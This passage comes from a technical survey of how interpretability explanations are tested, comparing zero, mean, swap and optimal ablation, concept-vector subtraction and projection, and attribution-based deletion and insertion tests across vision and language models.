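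Mean replacement and swapping both preserve any information that is the same for every input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a tiny network whose weights a compiler wrote from a known program. At each position in a string of letters, the network outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each letter. Zeroing that connection removes the position information and breaks the program, but swapping in the value from another string changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every string. Earlier researchers had included this connection in the correct set of connections when they tested three automatic search methods that relied on swaps, and the methods seemed to miss part of the set. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct set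 as the connections that matter under swapping, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without the component. Their measure is the ablation loss gap. For a replacement value r,

gap(r) = average over inputs x of L( f(h with r in place of the component), f(h) ),

where L is a loss that compares the ablated model's output with the original model's output. For language models they use the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of word probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The inputs come from the task under study, so the gap describes a component's importance for that task.

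A total ablation replaces the component's value with one that is independent of the input. Zero, the component's mean value and its value on a randomly chosen input all qualify. Its value on a matched prompt does not, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and can carry information about it.

Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant r* that minimizes the gap. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation can give a smaller gap. Zero and the mean are constants, so their gaps can't be smaller than gap(r*). If the replacement is drawn at random, independently of the input, the gap is the average of gap(r) over the values that might be drawn, and an average can't be lower than the minimum, gap(r*). There is no formula for r*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

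Experimenters want the smallest gap because a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes the component's information about the input, which is the effect they want to measure. It may also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The later layers may then respond as if to a different input, or they may receive a combination of signals that no training input produced.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, in which a single component determines the label. If the component's information disappeared, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. If the experimenter inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The component is equally important in both cases, so the difference in loss is entirely due to spoofing.

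The spoofing objection is more precise than the common complaint that ablation pushes activations off-distribution. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron nearly always produces a combination that never occurred in training. Some of these combinations are harmless because later layers respond the same way to the old and new values. A swap can also spoof even when the resulting activation is ordinary, as in the two-label example.

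They used the Mary and John task to compare six methods on 156 components of GPT-2 (all its attention heads and the blocks that process each word position separately). The table leaves out the mean over the matched prompts, which behaved much like the ordinary mean.

| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
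| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random other prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, substituting the best constant does only about a ninth of the damage that zeroing does. Li and Janson attribute the rest to spoofing. The rank correlations matter more for testing a ranking of components, since a method could inflate every gap by the same factor and leave the order intact. Zeroing changed the order, and its ranking agreed far less with the one from matched prompts than any other method's did. The matched prompts aren't ground truth, so the high correlation for the optimal constant shows only that two methods designed to avoid spoofing largely agree.

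Optimal ablation does not return latent 1 to first place in our example. Li and Janson show that the best constant is the mean when the later layers are linear in the component (with coefficients that don't depend on it) and the loss is squared error. On the first input, latent 1 would again have no effect. Its average gap over the dataset would still be 9, because it varies, and the method is meant to measure this average. An explanation of a single output is a different kind of claim, and ablating with a constant fitted to a whole task can fail to test it.

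A component can also affect the output and still have a small optimal gap, which shows only that a fixed value works as well as the real one on this task. If every prompt in the task calls for a name, the fixed value may well include an instruction to produce a name. Li and Janson acknowledge two further limits. Some components may carry such exact information that no constant is neutral, in which case some spoofing remains. The fitted constant may also activate mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely in complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would be wasteful for a model, but they don't test it.

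Fitted constants are also less practical for deletion curves. The best constant for one latent depends on which others have been removed, so in principle the experimenter has to refit the constants at every step of the curve, which isn't necessary when replacing latents with zero or their mean.

### Circuits under different ablations

The fullest evidence on how much these choices matter comes from studies of circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim performs a particular task. To test this claim, they usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains. This is the reverse of the deletion test, but the experimenter still has to choose a replacement value.

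Miller and colleagues surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then re-tested a published circuit for the Mary and John task. They measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one in logits, and scored the circuit by the percentage of that preference that remained after ablation. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87% using mean replacement.

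Miller and colleagues ablated either nodes, which changes a component's output for every later component, or edges, which changes it for only one. They used either means or values from prompts with other names as replacements, and ablated either at all word positions or only at those specified in the circuit's definition. Edge ablation gave substantially higher scores than node ablation. Values from other prompts gave lower scores than means, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores. Some combinations gave the circuit a score above 100%, and others a score below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name. Ablating edges at the specified positions, the combination closest to what the circuit's discoverers had claimed, gave a median well over 100%, so the circuit on its own favoured the right name more strongly than the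 whole model does.

The score even depended on whether the preferences were averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real prompts. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Even when the average score was good, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

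A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays gives a clear example of spoofing. Mean replacement throughout the model lowered accuracy to about 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three sports. Swapping in values from prompts about an athlete in a different sport lowered it to 0%, because those values supplied a wrong answer.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation is part of the definition of the task. They recommend replacing the removed component's activation with zero if the circuit should include whatever determines that the next word is a name, and with its mean if the circuit should only pick the right name. This works well when the researcher knows which of the two the explanation covers, but many explanations don't specify this.

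Li and Janson searched for better circuits of the same size as the published one and found one whose optimal gap was 29% lower. With the other replacement values, smaller circuits had gaps 84% to 85% lower than the published circuit's. They take this as support for optimal ablation, because people who had studied the mechanism closely chose the published circuit, and only optimal ablation rates it as nearly the best available. This argument assumes that the published circuit is right. If it is wrong, the larger improvements under the other methods could be real.

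### When zero and the mean agree

Most later studies have varied only the replacement value, with mixed results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zero and by 36.3 when they were replaced with the mean, a difference smaller than the variation between samples. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. *Beyond Importance* (2026) tested 24 groups of components in GPT-2 on recalling facts, and the same group came first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt.

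Other results were less stable. *Thinking Sparks!* compared reasoning-associated heads with heads from the base model, but mean replacement of either set lowered a benchmark score from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely distinguished them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts language models to languages with little training text, repeated its circuit tests with zero instead of the mean and found that the faithfulness scores varied more. One comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 69.9% of the model's accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed, yet zeroing that set reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that a high score of this kind can come from redundancy, or from removing heads that had been interfering.

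*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) helps to explain why some models are more sensitive than others to the choice between zero and mean ablation. It used both methods to ablate the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule in seven language models, then correlated the resulting drops in accuracy. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models are within about 0.0001 of zero, while GPT-2's are often far from it. This matches the formulas for the linear case, where the two methods differ by the term w²μ². Checking the averages first takes little compute and will often show a researcher whether the choice matters.

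The same study shows why the random control needs the same replacement value as the test. Under mean replacement, the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but random units also lowered it by 5.82%.

The two methods can give very different results. In a small 2026 experiment, a hobbyist trained an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, found a feature that responds to repeated words, and looked for the attention head that drives it. Zeroing one head cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. The head's constant output may support the feature, or zeroing may disrupt the layer, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It covers one layer of one model, and nobody has replicated the sizes of the effects, so it isn't evidence of how common such disagreements are.

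### Subtracting a concept vector or projecting it out

A concept vector has no single number to overwrite, so the experimenter can instead subtract the vector from h or project it out, as in the smallest-change removal described earlier. Projection removes h's entire component along the vector, whereas subtraction removes a fixed amount regardless of that component's size.

If h = (5, 5) again and the concept vector is m = (6, 8), which has length 10, then h extends 7 units along the direction of m. Subtracting m gives (−1, −3), which extends −3 units along that direction. This removes too much, so the later layers receive evidence against the concept when they should receive none. Projection gives (0.8, −0.6), as before, and would give the same result if m were twice as long.

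*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) used subtraction to test LACOAT, a method for explaining text classifiers. LACOAT clusters the activations of words as they occur in the training texts and treats each cluster as a concept. For a new text, it finds the positions that contributed most to the prediction and assigns each to a cluster. In the last layer of a sentiment classifier, the position that matters most is a summary token, whose vector the classifier uses to compute the label. The corresponding concept is a cluster of sentences with similar summary vectors.

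They averaged the activations in the chosen cluster, subtracted the average from the summary vector, and ran the classifier again. As a control, they subtracted five random vectors of the same length and averaged the results. The model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned for each task.

| Task | Original accuracy | Concept subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Labels changed, concept | Labels changed, random |
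|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 96.31% | 55.91% | 96.09% | 43.98% | 0.14% |
| Toxicity | 91.55% | 51.78% | 91.93% | 46.44% | 0.13% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.69% | 82.08% | 88.12% | 8.83% | 0.55% |

Yu and colleagues suspect that the effect is smaller in the third task because the relevant information is spread over several concepts. In the other two tasks, the contrast with the random vectors is very large, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. LACOAT assigns a text to a cluster of similar summary vectors, so subtracting the cluster's average probably removes most of the vector, including everything it has in common with texts of any sentiment. An accuracy of 55.91% on a two-class task is what one would expect if the classifier had little useful information left. The random vectors are also a weak control, because in this model's 768 dimensions a random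 direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction the classifier relies on, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. Subtracting the average of a different cluster would have been a harder and more informative comparison.

Projection avoids the overshoot. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare LACOAT with a new method, VQLC, and with K-means clustering. VQLC trains a small network to assign each activation to the nearest of a fixed set of learned vectors and to reconstruct the activation from that vector. Each concept is the average of the encoded activations assigned to one vector. VQLC was designed to handle more text than LACOAT. It needed about 2.5 GB of memory for 500,000 words or word pieces, while LACOAT's clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 and failed on larger collections.

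They projected the assigned concept out of the last-layer vector that determines the prediction and measured the change in the model's confidence. VQLC produced the largest change in six of the nine dataset-model combinations in their main comparison. In RoBERTa, the changes ranged from 0.47 to 0.73, and the three methods were never more than 0.017 apart on any one dataset. The differences were clearer in Llama-2, where the changes on the three datasets were 0.028, 0.060 and 0.123 for VQLC and 0.010, 0.023 and 0.050 for K-means. Even the largest of these is far below the smallest change in RoBERTa, so the choice of model affected the score much more than the choice of explanation method.

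They also compared VQLC with SAE features in a Qwen language model. The confidence changes were 0.444 for VQLC and 0.338 for SAE features on news topics, 0.296 and 0.058 on film reviews, and 0.304 and 0.093 on toxicity. For the SAE features, they grouped activations by their most active feature, averaged each group and projected out the average. This differs from the SAE ablation described earlier because they removed only one direction per text, and that direction was not the feature's own direction vᵢ.

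Projection doesn't escape the choice between zero and the mean, because it sets the extent along the concept's direction to zero. If the activations in a layer share a large average μ, then any average of a group of them points partly along μ, and projecting it out removes some of what all inputs have in common. The alternative is to project around the mean, with

h′ = μ + P(h − μ),

where P removes the part along the concept vector. Li and Janson use this form in a separate experiment on reading predictions from intermediate layers. For h = (5, 5), the concept vector (6, 8) and an average of (3, 1), the result is (2.36, 1.48), which extends 2.6 units along the concept's direction, exactly as far as the average does. Running both versions would show how much of the change in confidence comes from the concept and how much from the activation that every text shares.

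## Which explanations pass the test?

The simplest way to explain an output is to rank latents by how strongly they activate. Under ablation, this ranking nearly always does worse than rankings that trace the output back through the later layers. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* reported this pattern in 2022 for UNet and DeepLabV3+, which mark the pixels that belong to each kind of object, and for YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes around objects.

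The experimenters took 100 random predictions and ran deletion and insertion tests on the channels in a layer, with zero as the replacement value. They recorded the logit of the class for a box, and the average logit over the pixels for a marked region. They repeated the tests in about 20 layers of each network and averaged the scores.

Two of the rankings used only activation, either the channel's maximum or its average over the picture. The others used relevance, an estimate of how much a channel contributed to the output. One of these was the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the channel changes slightly. The rest came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each neuron supplied. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and receives inputs of 3 and 1 from two neurons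 in the layer below, those neurons get 6 and 2. If the inputs are 3 and −2, they add up to only 1, and the neurons get 24 and −16. Such large opposing scores make the basic rule, LRP-ε, noisy. LRP-z⁺ ignores negative inputs and assigns 8 and 0. LRP-γ is a compromise that favours positive inputs, and at its usual setting it assigns about 17 and −9.

Each cell in the table gives the deletion score followed by the insertion score. The deletion score here is the area over the curve, so higher is better for both.

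| Ranking | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 4.32 / 5.18 | 3.24 / 3.27 | 2.39 / 2.78 | 1.45 / 1.37 |
| LRP-γ | 4.90 / 5.54 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.02 / 2.60 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4.57 / 4.96 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.85 / 2.46 | 1.20 / 1.65 |
| Gradient | 4.81 / 5.65 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.38 | 1.09 / 1.19 |
| Maximum activation | 3.03 / 3.72 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.46 / 2.15 | 0.83 / 1.15 |
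| Average activation | 2.91 / 3.63 | 2.11 / 2.36 | 1.43 / 2.09 | 1.00 / 1.35 |

Relevance beat activation in every comparison except one, in which the gradient had a lower insertion score than average activation on YOLOv6. The results were much less clear about which kind of relevance to use. The gradient did best on DeepLabV3+ and LRP-ε on YOLOv5, while LRP-γ had the highest deletion score on UNet. The gradient and LRP-ε often caused the steepest change at first, but LRP-γ and LRP-z⁺ often did better after many channels had been removed.

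The experimenters also tested individual explanations. Relevance scores suggested that YOLOv6 relied on dog channels when it detected frisbees. Zeroing those channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in pictures that contained a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. When the experimenters painted the dog out of one picture, the network missed the frisbee. They found a similar dependence between surfboards and people. Zeroing the person channels affected surfboard detection more than zeroing the surfboard channels affected person detection. This fits the training pictures, where 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. The frisbee result is stronger evidence for its explanation than a good average score would be, because the explanation also correctly predicted when zeroing the channels would have no effect.

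### Ranking the latents of CLIP

Relevance also beat activation in the CLIP experiment described earlier, in which Dreyer and colleagues zeroed the top ten of 30,000 SAE latents. They compared six orders of removal:

- **Activation** ranks latents by aᵢ alone.
- **Logit Lens** ignores how active a latent is on the photograph. It sends the latent's vector through the remaining layers on its own and takes the cosine of the result with the text.
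- **Activation times Logit Lens** multiplies the two.
- **Activation times gradient** is aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ, where y is the match between picture and text. It estimates how far y would fall if aᵢ were zero, on the assumption that y changes in a straight line.
- **Integrated gradients** drops that assumption by averaging the gradient over several steps between zero and the real activation. Dreyer and colleagues used ten steps, so it took about ten times as much computation.
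- **Random** shuffles the active latents.

The deletion column gives the range over two runs, one with a separate ranking for each photograph and one with a single ranking per class. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better for insertion.

| Order | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Activation times Logit Lens | 16.60–17.53 | 24.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.85–17.74 | 23.14 |
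| Logit Lens | 20.02 | 29.22 |
| Activation | 19.20–21.47 | 19.55 |
| Random | 25.33–25.74 | 9.96 |

Dreyer and colleagues propose activation times gradient, which scored 16.76 on deletion, close to the best of the other methods. They report that it recovered the output fastest under insertion. Every method, including activation alone, beat the random order by a wide margin on both tests.

Logit Lens was well behind integrated gradients on deletion but well ahead on insertion. The way insertion begins can explain this. When only one latent is active, the picture's vector points in that latent's direction however weak the activation is (leaving aside the SAE's constant vector and error term), so its match with the text equals the latent's Logit Lens score. For example, if a latent has an activation of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the text, removing it from a vector of length 10 changes the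 match by no more than about 0.01, but restoring it alone produces a match of 0.9. Logit Lens is therefore a good guide to what a latent could do by itself, but a poor one to what it is doing in a particular photograph. It also scored best when Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over random photographs, since it is the only method that doesn't need photographs to compute its scores.

The methods that did well on deletion all estimate the effect of removing a latent, so their success partly reflects the choice of test. A check that doesn't remove latents is more convincing, and Dreyer and colleagues ran one on a skin-lesion classifier. Activation times gradient ranked latents for red and pink backgrounds among the most important for the answer "not melanoma", with 4.9% and 2.8% of the total relevance. The researchers then added red to the pictures. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5%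 to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, as one would expect if the classifier used red as evidence against melanoma. They also retrained the classifier with random noise along the direction of the red latent, to reduce its reliance on red. After that, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 points.

### Concepts found by matrix factorisation

Concept methods first build a dictionary and then rank the concepts in it, so a removal test scores both steps together. In *COCKATIEL*, Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023) extended *CRAFT* from pictures to text. They trained the language model RoBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and used non-negative matrix factorisation to find concepts in the activations near its output. They named the concepts by hand based on the words associated with them, using names such as "the worst movie" and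 "boring/stupid movie" for concepts in negative reviews.

They ranked the concepts by total Sobol index, a measure from statistics. To compute it, the experimenter multiplies each concept's coefficient by a random number, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. The index for concept i is

Sᵢ = average of Var(y when only concept i's multiplier varies) / Var(y),

where the average is over the settings of the other multipliers. It is the share of the variation in the output that concept i is involved in, including its interactions with other concepts. In the four-latent network from earlier, the contributions were 6, 2, 1 and 0. Variance grows with the square of the contribution, so the indices are 0.88, 0.10, 0.02 and 0, which gives the same ranking.

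On ten sets of 10,000 reviews, removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the output faster than removing them in random order, and much faster than removing them in reverse. Insertion gave the same result. This is a modest success, because computing the index already involves masking concepts and observing the output. The index also doesn't depend on the sign of a concept's effect. If the second latent in the example contributed −2 instead of 2, it would still rank second, but removing it would raise the output.

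Jourdan and colleagues separately measured agreement with people, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. They used 994 beer reviews in which annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. On a combined measure of precision and recall, their concepts scored 47 out of 100, against 40.9 for the next best method. They chose the best-matching concept for each aspect on the same reviews they used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it would on new reviews.

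A dictionary can also lose information that the classifier needs. Factorisation tries to reproduce the activations as closely as possible, but some small errors in an activation change the output a great deal. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took pictures that the classifier ResNet-34 had labelled correctly and passed CRAFT's reconstructions of their activations to its final layer. For the class "train", only 40% of the pictures kept the right label. FACE avoids this by adding a second term to the objective. In the notation used earlier, it looks for non-negative U and V that minimise

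½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL( f(A), f(UVᵀ) ).

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence between the class probabilities computed from the real activations and those computed from the reconstruction. With this term, every picture in the examined classes kept its label. For ResNet-34 on ImageNet pictures, the reconstruction error was 0.497, worse than CRAFT's 0.451, but the divergence was slightly lower, at 0.220 against CRAFT's 0.240.

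Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with CRAFT and ICE, another factorisation method, using 25 concepts for each. They used 10,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of the COCO collection, and 4,000 faces from CelebA that had one of four attributes, such as grey hair. Their C-Deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve as concepts are removed, so a higher score is better.

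| Data | Network | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO | ResNet-34 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO | MobileNetV2 | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
| CelebA | ResNet-34 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA | MobileNetV2 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE also had the highest insertion scores, between 0.969 and 0.978. Its lead over CRAFT in deletion is large on ImageNet and COCO, but on CelebA it is only about the size of the variation between CRAFT's runs.

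If the curves start from each method's own reconstruction, CRAFT may have had an advantage, because a class with 40% accuracy before the experimenter removes anything already has more than half of the area above its curve. FACE won despite this. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that scores on CelebA are low because a classifier with only four classes relies on fewer features, so removing some of them disrupts it less. Chance accuracy may also contribute. A classifier with no useful features left still has to choose one of the four classes and will be right about a quarter of the time, which limits the area over the curve.

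The higher scores on ImageNet and COCO are harder to interpret. FACE concentrates importance in fewer concepts than the other methods do. If a single concept in the dictionary held everything the classifier needs and the other 24 were empty, accuracy could collapse at the first removal, and the score would be 0.98. That explanation would be accurate but tell people very little. The main comparison also doesn't include removing FACE's own concepts in random order, which would have helped separate the quality of the ranking from the quality of the dictionary.

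The choice of method changes the explanation. For pictures of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead and FACE features of the face. Bhusal and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the classifier uses cues people wouldn't expect. They haven't tested whether people understand FACE's concepts better or worse than those of the other methods.

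### Attribution scores that come from a probe

In language models, attribution scores have sometimes done much worse. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested them on GPT-2 Small with one-sentence film reviews and an SAE with 32,768 features. The experimenters trained two probes (small classifiers that take activations as input) to tell positive reviews from negative ones. A linear probe was right 76.1% of the time, and a small neural network that used only 116 of the features was right 73.5% of the time. The experimenters then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a simple gradient method to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's answer.

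To test the scores, the experimenters changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how this affected the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word. In one test, they added a small amount to each of the 116 features in turn and checked whether the scores predicted the size and direction of the effect. For SHAP on the neural probe, the rank correlations were 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction. The linear probe's weights predicted direction (0.410) better than size (0.096). For a linear probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods give identical scores by algebra, so the study contains eleven distinct tests of this kind. Four remained significant after a correction for multiple testing.

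On the neural probe, SHAP and the two gradient methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. Using that agreement as a check would have been misleading, because the scores were only weakly related to what the features did in GPT-2.

These scores explain the probe, but the interventions measure GPT-2's behavior. The experimenters chose this mismatch because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. But a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word, and an attribution method that correctly gives that feature a high score will still fail the test. The poor correlations are therefore stronger evidence against using probes to explain GPT-2 than against SHAP itself.

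The same study qualifies the advantage, mentioned earlier, of per-sentence scores over averaged ones. On 100 sentences, the experimenters ablated features that ranked in the top 20 by either kind of score. Each cell of the table gives the average correlation for per-sentence SHAP scores, then for averaged scores.

| Probe | Features compared | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
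| Linear | all | 0.414 / −0.269 | 0.135 / −0.158 |
| Linear | active only | 0.202 / 0.285 | 0.144 / −0.311 |
| Neural | all | 0.345 / −0.223 | 0.102 / −0.239 |
| Neural | active only | 0.077 / 0.371 | 0.094 / −0.438 |

Per-sentence scores predicted the size of the effect much better than averaged scores when the comparison included inactive features, but no better when it excluded them. Many features with high average scores are inactive in a given sentence, and ablating them does nothing. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from knowing which features were active, which the experimenter can check without an explanation method. Per-sentence scores still predicted the direction of the effect better after inactive features were excluded, but they predicted it only weakly, and the gap is large mainly because averaged scores tended to predict the wrong direction.

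### Added and removed sentiment

Low correlations like these could mean that the scores are wrong or that the test isn't sensitive enough. To find out which, the experimenters made 100 pairs of sentences in which they knew the cause of the change. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. These edits to the text in turn changed the activations of the SAE features.

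They first checked GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful", which moved in the expected direction in 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions. Then they tested how well the attribution scores identified the features whose activations had changed, using AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is chance). Finally, they ablated the features and correlated the effects with the scores on the edited sentence.

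| Edit to the sentence | Score | AUROC for changed features | Correlation with ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment added | SHAP, per sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Sentiment added | SHAP, averaged | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Sentiment added | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |
| Sentiment removed | SHAP, per sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Sentiment removed | SHAP, averaged | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Sentiment removed | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |

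The scores identified the changed features much better than chance when the edit added sentiment, but were close to chance when it removed sentiment. The result for added sentiment shows that the test can detect a good score, so an insensitive test isn't the only reason for the weak correlations on ordinary reviews.

The experimenters suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features, none of which changes enough to stand out. A simpler reason may be that deleting a word such as "dreadful" probably turns off the feature it activated. An explanation of the new sentence is then unlikely to name that feature, and setting it to zero changes nothing. In general, ablation by zeroing can test whether an output depends on something present in the input, but not whether the output is low because something is missing. To test that, the experimenter would have to switch the missing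 feature on and see whether the output recovers.

SHAP measures contributions relative to a set of background examples, and the choice of background can easily inflate the AUROC. The experimenters used ordinary training sentences. If they had used the original sentence, each SHAP score would have been proportional to the change in the feature's activation, and the AUROC would have been high by construction.

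### Predicting an ablation from the model's own gradient

Gradient-based scores do much better when the gradient comes from the language model itself. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* compares them with scores from a linear probe in four models, on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. The researchers used 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to test them. The gradient predicts that zeroing a latent will change the output by

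−Σₜ aₜ (v · ∇fₜ),

where aₜ is the latent's activation at word position t, v is its direction and ∇fₜ is the gradient of the output at that position. One backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for every latent at once, so this takes far less computation than ablating thousands of latents one by one. The probe's prediction comes from a regression of the output on the latent's activation at the final position, over many prompts.

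Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below chance because the researchers counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe that reads only the final position has to predict zero for the many latents that are never active there. Averaging the probe's inputs over all positions removed most of these zero predictions, but the probe still overstated the effects.

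A latent's discovery score can be a poor guide to its ablation effect. For example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. The researchers ranked latents for this task with FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that allows for dependence between features. Zeroing the top latent barely changed the probability. Zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this removed a vector only a quarter as long. The gradient approximately predicted both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

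More data wouldn't necessarily fix the probe. Suppose two activations always have the same value in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first can predict the output perfectly, but changing the first alone has no effect on the output. The paper proves more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they never vary across the prompts, no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone can determine its effect, or even whether it is positive or negative.

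The paper also divides the gap between the probe's prediction and the gradient's into three parts. The first arises because the slope of a line fitted across prompts can differ from the model's local sensitivity. The second arises when the probe responds to something other than what the intervention changes, as with the two matching activations. The third matters for ablation in particular, because a latent may be most active on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on one prompt, where each unit adds 3 to the output, and an activation of 0 on another, where each unit would subtract 1. Zeroing it lowers the output by 6 on the first prompt and doesn't change it on the second, for an average drop of 3. Multiplying the average activation by the average sensitivity would predict a drop of only 1.

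The researchers then used each score to choose up to ten latents per task, removed the whole set, and measured the effect on new prompts. The last two columns show how much larger the effect was for sets chosen by gradient than for the alternatives, in standard deviations of the log-probability of the right answer.

| Model | Direction right, gradient | Direction right, probe | Advantage over probe sets | Advantage over FDFI sets |
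|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.454 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.506 | −0.209 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.137 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.309 | 0.206 |

In every task and model, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by the probe, by correlation or by rank tests. FDFI did better than the gradient in Gemma-2-2B. The gradient is accurate only for small changes. When the researchers pushed a latent to five times its largest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of the latents they tested. Removing ten latents together is also a larger change than removing one, and adding up ten separate predictions leaves out any interaction between the latents.

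## How do tests that delete pixels or words work, and where do they fail?

Input deletion removes pixels or words, usually those with the highest attribution scores first, and runs the whole network again. The experimenter has to decide how many to remove at each step and what to put in their place. This replacement, called the fill, may be black, grey, a blur, random noise or new content from a generative model. In a text, the experimenter can delete a word or replace it with a placeholder or words from another text.

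Removing the lowest-scoring parts first shows whether the remaining parts are enough to maintain the output. *AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026), a study of images, sound and brain recordings, uses both orders and measures the area between the two resulting curves. This area should average zero for a random ranking, which also provides a check on the test itself.

Researchers choose the step size mostly to limit computation. A typical picture for an image classifier has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time would take over 50,000 runs. Samek and colleagues removed squares of 81 pixels. Hsieh and colleagues removed 5% of the input at a time and stopped once they had removed half.

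### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Tests on text often remove all the highlighted words at once. The ERASER benchmark (DeYoung et al., 2020) made two measures standard. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the experimenter removes the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero.

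*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a confidence of 0.78. An explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words the confidence is 0.72, so sufficiency is 0.06. If removing them lowered the confidence to 0.60, comprehensiveness would be 0.18. It would probably be higher if "witty" did not still support the positive label.

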